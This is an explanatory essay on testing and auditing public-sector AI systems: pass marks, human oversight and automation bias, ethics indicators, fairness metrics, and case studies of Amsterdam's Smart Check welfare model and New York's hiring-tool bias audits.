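NIST's testing centre published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) says evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record whether a benchmark measures this directly or by proxy, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

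The draft also treats automated benchmarks as less effective where people are part of the process, as they are in many public-sector systems. If an officer reviews the checker's output, the office needs to know how often the officer and the checker together get a claim wrong, and a benchmark of the checker alone can't measure that.

The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft but wanted it to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. This seems right for any system that can act without asking. For a tool that only drafts text for someone to read, testing more varied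 cases may be more useful than the extra runs.

In August NIST published another draft, on designing tests around a system's intended use. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being good once people make it a target. A vendor that knows which benchmark the office will use can tune its product to that benchmark without making it better at reading claims.

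### Setting the pass mark first

A Chinese national standard sets pass marks for some tests, but reviewers elsewhere usually have to choose their own. They can sensibly start from the harm that failures cause. If the welfare office handles 20,000 claims a month and decides it can correct at most 20 wrongly delayed ones, the checker's failure rate has to be below 0.1%. Showing this requires 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

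Such a strict test will also reject some good systems. A checker with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the office's limit, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The office could instead run 4,750 trials and allow one failure. A checker at the 0.1% limit would still have only about a 5% chance of passing, while the better checker's chance would rise from 74% to about 92%. Whether that improvement is worth 1,750 more trials depends mostly on how much it costs to check each answer.

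The reviewer should settle all this in writing before seeing any results. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document by government AI institutes from several countries in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration. AISI already writes its methods and drafts its report before getting a model. If there is a pass mark, the plan should also specify what counts as a failure, who settles disputed cases, which subgroups must pass separately and what happens if the developer asks for another try.

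Using separate cases for tuning and for the final test, as in capability tests, leaves fewer for each. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. An office with 1,000 cases would have only 200 to 300 for the final test. If the system passed them all, the office could show only that its failure rate was below 1.5% with 200 cases, or below 1% with 300. It would need far more cases to show a rate below 0.1%.

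A reviewer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion without falsifying anything. If the checker scores 96.2%, 95% seems a natural standard, but if it scores 94.1%, 90% does. Suppose the checker fails on two of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer then excludes both as too unusual to count. The reviewer can now report no failures and an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, less than half the bound that the full results support. The reviewer would probably never have checked the 998 successes for unusual claims.

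Repeated attempts have the same effect. A system right at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but if the vendor can try ten times with fresh cases and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 40%. When a reviewer learns during testing that the original mark was a poor one, the honest course is to still report the result against it, explain the change, and test the system against the new mark on unused cases.

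## Turning ethical and social principles into checks

The welfare office could set a pass mark for its document checker because a document is either present or missing. Human dignity and accountability can't be measured this way, and people who accept the same principle often disagree about what satisfies it. For example, if a reviewer asks whether a program that ranks housing-benefit claims is transparent, the vendor may point to its technical manual. But a claimant whose rent money has stopped wants a reason she can use in an appeal, which the manual probably doesn't contain.

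The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) notes that organisations had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, nearly all of which mention values such as privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argued that vague principles are hard to enforce because nobody can verify them.

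### From a value to an observable fact

The group proposed a method with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value, for example whether the developer discloses where the system's data came from. People usually can't observe a criterion directly, so they need an indicator, such as whether the developer has documented the data's origin. An observable is what a reviewer finds and records for that indicator, in this case anything from complete logs with version control to no records at all.

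Each step down is a choice that people have to argue for, because a criterion doesn't follow logically from a value. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the example of a lake where residents who drink the water and people who fish all want good water quality, but low phosphate is better for drinking water than for the fish. The two groups could agree on the phosphate level and still disagree about whether that level is good.

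*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the method into a detailed specification, VDE SPEC 90012. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator is a question with graded answers from A (best) to G. The assessor converts the grades to scores from 0 to 6, averages them under each criterion, and then averages the criteria under each value. A few indicators, however, can decide a criterion by themselves.

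Averaging can hide a serious failure. Accountability has three criteria: record-keeping during development, channels for feedback, and human oversight. A product with an A on the first two and a G on human oversight scores (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2, which is a C. A buyer who sees only the C cannot tell that oversight got the worst possible grade.

### Working through human oversight

European data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid the restriction by having someone routinely approve the computer's output, since official guidance requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The restriction may matter even for programs that only select cases. In a 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens)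 urgently asked the country's tax administration for a plan to test its automated selection tools against this rule.

For the housing-benefit program, the value at stake is accountability, meaning that an officer answers for each decision to withhold money. A reasonable criterion is that the officer makes a real decision about every claim the program flags for checking. The table breaks this criterion into things a reviewer can observe, with invented results from a pilot.

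| Indicator | Observable | Pilot result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer uses information that the program lacked | Share of flagged claims for which the officer opened the original documents | 55% | Officers may open documents without reading them |
| The officer is free to disagree | Share of flagged claims that the officer clears (the override rate) | 3% | A low rate is fine if nearly all flags are right |
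| The officer has enough time | Median time per flagged claim | 4 minutes | Some claims are easy |
| The officer notices wrong flags | Share of planted false flags that the officer clears | 62 of 100 | Planted claims may be unlike real ones |

The override rate means little until the reviewer knows how often the flags are wrong. Suppose the program flags 1,000 claims and officers clear 30. The reviewer has specialists recheck a random 200 of the flagged claims without seeing the officers' decisions, and they find errors in 80 of those claims. About 600 of the 1,000 flags are then false, and officers have let at least 570 or so of them stand. If the specialists had found errors in 97% of the sample, a 3% override rate would be about what to expect from careful officers.

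Time per case is easier to interpret if the reviewer also times the specialists. If the specialists needed 20 minutes for a proper check, a median of four minutes among officers is worrying. The reviewer may be able to predict this before the pilot, because a staffing plan that gives each officer 100 flagged claims in a seven-hour day leaves about four minutes per claim.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether human assessors notice an algorithm's mistakes. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the Dutch authority's draft guidance suggests counting how often assessors reject an algorithm's output and planting misleading outputs to see whether they notice. The guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes mistakes that would make good test cases. A misplaced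 comma can make an amount look fraudulently high, and an address field may be blank because the person's address is protected.

The test needs a comparison group, because officers might miss planted errors that are hard to spot. If other officers see the same 100 claims without the flags and clear 90, compared with 62 when the flags are present, the gap of 28 percentage points suggests automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The reviewer should also include flagged claims that do contain errors, because otherwise an officer who clears everything will get a perfect score. The claimants should be fictional so that the test doesn't cause anyone to lose rent money.

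The office would learn much more from these results than from the specification's own grades for human oversight. Under VDE SPEC 90012, an assessor can skip indicators that don't match the type of human control in use. For a system where a human makes the final decision, the only two left are whether the developer has documented the expertise users need to judge the results and how easily users understand the system. The housing-benefit program could get an A on both even if its officers approved nearly every flag. Officers might even be more likely to do this if the tool took little effort to use.

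The EU's AI Act doesn't yet fill this gap. As VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains, the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, resist automation bias, and override or stop the system. The European standard meant to turn these duties into engineering measures was still in development in February 2026.

Poor results are not necessarily the officers' fault. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned against blaming individual assessors for errors caused by an organisation's broader choices, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. They added that having a human assessor can make a system look more legitimate while making it less accountable. An officer with four minutes per claim can be blamed for a wrong decision they had no fair chance to prevent.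 The remedy would be more staff or fewer flags, and more training would probably do little.

### Evidence about process and evidence about outcomes

Training records, job descriptions and manuals are evidence about process, while override rates and planted-error results are evidence about outcomes. Process evidence is easy to collect and usually exists before launch, whereas outcome evidence requires at least a pilot. Process evidence can also explain a bad result. For example, the staffing plan may show why officers miss false flags.

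Process evidence can fail to show what people do. Every officer may have passed a course on automation bias and still defer to the flags. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that judging only processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Judging only processes also leaves ethically sensitive decisions to internal committees that outsiders often can't observe.

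Outcome evidence has different gaps. The office's records will show successful appeals but not the families who gave up before appealing. A harm that takes years to appear will not show up in a three-month pilot. Some wrongs have no measurable consequence. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, who extend the VCIO method in a 2025 paper, give the example of a job applicant who has already lost interest in the job when a system rejects them because of gender. The applicant loses nothing, but the rejection is still discriminatory.

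Outcome measures can also precisely capture the wrong thing. *REBAR* (2026), a VCIO-inspired benchmark for autonomous systems, takes its observables from test telemetry and simulation data, such as whether a system detected a specific vehicle. Such data is much harder to fake than a training certificate, but successful detection doesn't establish that the mission was justified.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

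Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to combine both kinds of evidence in a procedure that an outside assessor could follow. It has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix sets six groups, from leaders to affected communities, against the stages of a system's life. The assessor fills in how far each group was involved at each stage.
- An interview protocol contains questions for each group, such as what they were responsible for and which tools or processes they used.
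- A maturity matrix has 41 subcategories, each graded separately for process and outcomes on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The interviews supply the process grades, while data, code, test results and other records supply the outcome grades.
- A report template sets out the overall rating, the rating for each stage, the evidence and the recommendations. The assessor takes the recommendations from the description of the next grade up.

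For monitoring, for example, the top process grade requires a plan that includes regular interviews with users and affected people, and the top outcome grade requires the team to conduct them.

The weakest subcategory determines the overall rating. A system that is industry-leading in 40 subcategories and lagging in one gets the second-lowest of four ratings, which means it fails to meet baseline expectations. This prevents good paperwork from compensating for absent oversight, but a system with one serious gap gets the same overall rating as a system with forty. Assessors give the lowest rating only when they had too little access to judge, so a developer can't improve its rating by withholding records.

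Two of the researchers tried the procedure on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the software would probably have missed. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. It had not properly consulted the intended users, who received the tool poorly. The company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information on the tool's effects but had no way to get it.

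However, the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the process half of the maturity matrix much better than the outcome half. If an organisation had withheld the same material from a real assessor, the rules would have required the lowest rating.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts, found through their own contacts and referrals. The experts mostly thought the procedure was comprehensive and usable, but they judged it from a short presentation without trying it. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The researchers interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and a user at the housing agency doubted that people who need housing would understand the questions. PwC, which sells assurance services, co-sponsors the university centre that funded the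 research.

Kim and colleagues fairly call their evidence exploratory. It shows that structured interviews can find problems, but not that the procedure improves systems or that two assessors would give the same grades. Most such tools get even less testing. An earlier review that Kim and colleagues cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence that they were usable or effective.

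### Whether anyone can verify ethics

AI ethics researcher Brent Mittelstadt titled a 2019 article *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. A sceptic can go further and doubt that adding indicators helps. If the observables don't follow from the value, a perfect grade shows only that a system meets the observables somebody chose. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticises the VCIO method on similar grounds, saying the method doesn't make clear how its authors arrived at or defined its values.

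Critics also complain that checklists invite box-ticking. An organisation that needs a good grade will look for the easiest way to get it, which is often to write a new document. Measured outcomes can be gamed too. If the welfare office responds to its low override rate by requiring officers to clear 60% of flagged claims, officers can meet the target by clearing claims at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may use assurance for show, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would make this harder.

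A more serious worry is that detailed checks distract people from whether a system should be used at all. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its guidance is not a checklist and warns that its many questions may mask the fact that a decision is inherently unethical or that using an algorithm for it is morally problematic. For example, officers could oversee a program very well while it enforced a cruel rule.

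The best reply is that a stated criterion gives people something definite to dispute. A claimants' group can do little with an assurance that the office "takes human oversight seriously". If the office commits to spending at least 15 minutes on each flagged claim, the group can argue that 15 minutes is too short, or obtain the records and show that officers spend only four. Similarly, in the lake example, the people who fish can object to a phosphate limit only once somebody has proposed one.

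This reply is convincing if the criteria are public and outsiders can get them changed. It doesn't help much if a company writes its own criteria and publishes only the final grade. It also works better for specific findings than for labels, because others can check a claim like "officers cleared 62 of 100 planted false flags", while "ethics grade B" combines many choices that most readers will never see. A reviewer who uses grades should therefore publish the observables with them. The reviewer also has to consider separately whether the office should use an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, since a grade for oversight can't be used to decide that.

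### Who sets the thresholds

Someone still has to decide whether 62 out of 100 is good enough. Technical experts can estimate that the true rate is probably between about 52% and 71%, and work out what raising it would require, but they have no special authority to decide how many families should wait for rent money so that the office can catch more errors.

Technical specifications often leave others to decide what level a system must reach. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification sets no minimum grades, although companies, users or governments may set their own. A specification for police AI from the German standards institute DIN (2025) puts existing ethical values into practice without defining new ones or setting security levels.

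A German standard for low-risk systems, published in November 2025, goes further by setting required grades. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, the organisation first rates how much protection each criterion needs and then grades the system from A to D. A high need for protection requires an A, and a system that misses the required grade fails. This is better than an average with no pass mark. But because the organisation can rate its own need for protection, it has the same incentive to understate the risk as a department completing Canada's impact assessment.

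Experts' choices about what to measure also affect the result, and the experts come from a fairly narrow group. The contributors to VDE SPEC 90012 came mainly from universities, technology associations and companies such as Bosch, BASF, Siemens and SAP. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists PwC Germany, a testing company's AI laboratory and a research institute among the partners behind the newer standard. These organisations know a lot about testing, but some also sell testing services, and none represents people on benefits.

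Affected people know about harms that experts may overlook, such as how a month without rent money affects a family. The Digital Catapult, a British technology centre, consulted both AI practitioners and affected people when working out what its principles meant in practice, according to *Ethics as a service* (2021). But affected people disagree with each other, and those who come to a consultation may not be typical.

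Legislators have the best claim to decide how much harm is acceptable, because they answer to both claimants and taxpayers. But they can't set a number for every program, and a number in a statute would go out of date. It would be sensible for them to specify in law which harms matter most and who must set the threshold. For the housing-benefit program, the minister or the head of the agency could set the threshold and would publish it before the pilot. Experts would advise on what the office can measure, and claimants could challenge the threshold and the choice of indicators.

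### Principles that resist checking

Some principles have no good observable measures. *AI and Ethics* (2021) sorts eight common principles by how engineers could treat them as requirements, and reports that it is hard to establish whether a system adequately fulfils two of them: human, social and environmental well-being, and human-centred values.

A reviewer can partly check whether an office treats people with dignity by looking for specific violations, such as a form that makes claimants disclose humiliating details for no reason. Finding none doesn't establish that the office treats people with dignity. The Dutch authority describes how an online form replaced a home visit in which a civil servant talked to a family to assess their finances. An office can count how many people complete the form, but it will struggle to measure what they lost by no longer having that conversation.

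Effects on society as a whole are even harder to check, because a review of one program before launch can't measure them. A pilot can compare claimants whom the program ranks with claimants whom it doesn't, but if every welfare office in the country adopts similar programs, no unaffected group remains for comparison. Public trust in the benefits system might fall over ten years for many reasons. A hundred programs that each look harmless could together change how a state treats poor people.

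Successive standards have tended to cover such principles less. The AI Ethics Impact Group made environmental sustainability one of its six values in 2020. Two years later, VDE SPEC 90012 included it only as one criterion under fairness, and the 2025 standard for low-risk systems has no dimension for the environment or society. Leaving out effects that nobody can measure well makes a standard more rigorous, but readers may wrongly take a pass to mean that the assessor found these effects acceptable.

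One alternative is to judge how well an organisation has studied the effects. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* proposes criteria for the assessment process itself, including how it engages people and who oversees it. These criteria only provide evidence about the process, so an organisation could meet them and still reach the wrong conclusion. For these principles, a letter grade would make a reviewer's judgement look like a measurement. A reviewer can reasonably write down which effects they considered and why they judged them acceptable or not, so that others can respond to the argument.

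## Testing for fairness, with a worked case

Reviewers measure fairness more often than any other ethical principle, because they can count how a program treats different groups and compare the results. Deciding what to count is harder, because a program can treat two groups equally by one reasonable measure and very unequally by another, and further testing won't settle which measure is right.

### What to count

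Suppose the housing-benefit program handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups. The share of claims that contain errors, called the base rate, is 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. In both groups the program flags 80% of the claims that contain errors and 10% of those that don't.

In the first group, the system correctly flags 240 of the 300 claims with errors (true positives, or TP) and misses 60 (false negatives, FN). It wrongly flags 70 of the 700 claims without errors (false positives, FP) and does not flag the remaining 630 (true negatives, TN). In the second group, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 claims with errors and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 without.

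| Measure | In plain words | Formula | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all claims that the program flags | (TP + FP) / all claims | 31% | 17% |
| Detection rate | Share of claims with errors that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of claims without errors that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 77% | 47% |
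| False positive share | Share of all claims that it wrongly flags | FP / all claims | 7% | 9% |

Fairness could mean equal selection rates, equal error rates (both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate) or equal precision across groups. This program has equal error rates, and the vendor could truthfully advertise that. But when an officer calls in a claimant from the second group, the claim is more likely than not to be correct.

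### Why the measures conflict

If p is the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the selection rate is f + p(t − f). If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only if t equals f. The program would then flag correct claims at the same rate as faulty ones, which is no better than picking claims at random.

The odds that a flag is correct are p/(1 − p) × t/f. In the example, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in the first group (3/7 × 8) and about 0.9 to 1 in the second (1/9 × 8). Equal error rates therefore give unequal precision whenever base rates differ, unless the program never raises a false alarm. In practice, every program makes mistakes, so a reviewer who finds different base rates shouldn't expect all three kinds of equality.

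The office could make one of the other measures match, but each change would have a drawback. To raise the second group's selection rate to 31%, it would have to flag 140 more of that group's claims. Only 20 of the group's unflagged claims contain errors, so at least 120 of the new flags would be wrong. To raise the second group's precision to 77% while still catching 80% of errors, the office would have to cut that group's false-alarm rate to about 2.6%. People with correct claims would then be nearly four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

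A more accurate program reduces the conflict. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 2% in both groups, precision would be about 94% for one group and 82% for the other, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 13.

### Choosing a measure

The reviewer has to choose a measure and justify it by the harm at stake. Equal false-alarm rates suit a program whose main harm is investigating honest people. Equal precision matters more if officers treat a flag as evidence, since a flag should then be equally likely to be correct for each group. Equal selection rates make most sense when the reviewer distrusts the base rates. For example, if officers have spent years investigating one group more closely, their records will show more errors in that group even if both groups make equally many.

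Some measures also need data that the office may not have. An office that investigates only flagged claims can calculate precision and false positive share, but it can't calculate detection or false-alarm rates without checking a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. The reviewer should record the other measures, so that people who would have chosen differently can see what was given up.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

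Amsterdam went through all this with a real program. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code, had the city run tests on its data, and published the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The joint article, reprinted by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes how hard the city tried to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

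Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

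The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to produce a risk score, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual characteristics.

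The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using personal data on citizens without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing so much data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

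The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued the experiment. The council had objected to the whole experiment, so changing the variables could address only part of its complaint. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were "very scared there was going to be another scandal".

### The first test and the correction

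The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged the results by false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected equal precision as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on that choice.

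| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people whose applications needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because it divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including those the model was right to flag. The model wasn't given anyone's nationality, yet its flags still differed by nationality, so a reviewer can't rely on a vendor's assurance that a program doesn't use protected characteristics as evidence that it is fair.

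The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model more often wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

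When Amsterdam reweighted the data, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed the second problem because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. That describes what happened in Amsterdam fairly well, but it isn't always true, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

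Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with each added characteristic, and most are too small to test well.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described it as fairer than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

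The bias had now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the share that were warranted barely changed. It suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but not necessarily removed the bias.

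The city assessed the model more favorably, reporting that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The city therefore had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

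The city may have a point about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A rate 22% higher among women would be 12.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The city would have needed about 15,000 applications to measure the gap to within one percentage point either way. If the model wrongly flagged many more people than I have supposed, chance becomes a less likely explanation.

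An inconclusive result was still a problem because the city had required that the model not discriminate. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule discrimination out, though he wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

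No pilot can prove that a program has no bias at all. If the city had decided beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, it could have worked out how many applications it needed, or seen that it would never get enough.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

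The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio compares only selection rates, so it can't show whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group than from another. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers don't have to act on a bad result.

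In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

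The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for breaking the city's law is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these concerned Indigenous people.

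The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received two complaints in that period. The agency found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

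The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this means little because complaints are rare and reviewers miss most of the problems. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations proactively. That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the agency build cases, and a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms.

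### India's fairness standard

In 2023 India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary standard for the whole process of assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessor first rates the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and sets thresholds for them, and finally tests the system in different scenarios. A developer can certify itself or go to an independent assessor.

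Setting thresholds before testing would fill an obvious gap in New York's law, and a common procedure makes it harder for a vendor to pick whichever measure makes its product look best. But someone still has to choose the measures, and a rating can't reconcile measures that are incompatible. A buyer would need the separate results for each group as well as the rating. A good rating also applies only to the data in the test. Smart Check, for example, would probably have earned a good rating after the reweighting, a few months before its pilot went wrong.

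### Whether fairness audits help

Supporters of such audits can point out that Amsterdam's tests worked. The tests revealed bias in the first model and previously unmeasured bias among caseworkers, and gave the alderman grounds to stop before the city used the model more widely. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare algorithm disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Even New York's weak law seems to have made some employers think about their tools. One told the researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

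Critics reply that an audit can make a bad system look respectable. De Zwart said Amsterdam had used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, the city shouldn't use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. A bias test can't answer that objection, because it measures only how evenly the city scores applicants, not whether the city should score them at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. The council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

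The critics have a point about Amsterdam, where favourable test results helped the project proceed despite objections from the people it would affect. But testing also ended the project, because the city had said it would cancel it if it couldn't correct the bias. New York's employers face no such condition, so their audits are much more likely to make a system look acceptable without affecting whether it is used.

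Stopping Smart Check did not make welfare screening in Amsterdam fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

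## Putting the case to an ethics committee and to those affected

West Midlands Police, an English force, has been developing an algorithm that estimates the risk that someone involved in a stalking or harassment case will later commit or suffer a serious crime. Suppose it scores 10,000 suspects, 200 of whom will seriously harm somebody, and flags 80% of those 200 and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 1,140 people and be right about 160 of them, or 14%. Testers can establish those numbers, but not whether they are good enough. The 980 false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only prompts an officer to reread the file, but probably not if it leads to surveillance.

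An ethics committee can make that judgement. Its members can also ask whether the force should have such a tool at all, and consider uses that nobody has tested. The force's own committee did this with software that searches video evidence for objects, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. Members worried that widespread use would threaten privacy and the right to protest, a risk that testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed. They suggested limiting the software to serious crimes.

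Committees are bad at measuring things, however. They can't estimate a false-alarm rate by discussing it, so they need the test results in front of them.

### From submission to follow-up

If the welfare office takes its housing-benefit program to a committee, its submission should describe the program, the data, the people affected, the test results, the risks and the plan for when something goes wrong. China's rules on AI ethics review, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, require most of this. The office should also describe the alternatives it rejected, such as hiring more officers, because members who see only one option can't judge whether the office needs the program.

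Somebody then screens the case to decide how much attention it gets. Under the Chinese rules, two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but it goes to the full committee if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it. The Australian state of New South Wales screens with a questionnaire. Its Office for AI says the questionnaire takes less than 30 minutes, while the old assessment took days, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. A chatbot that helps the public apply for government services automatically counts as high-risk and goes to the state's committee.

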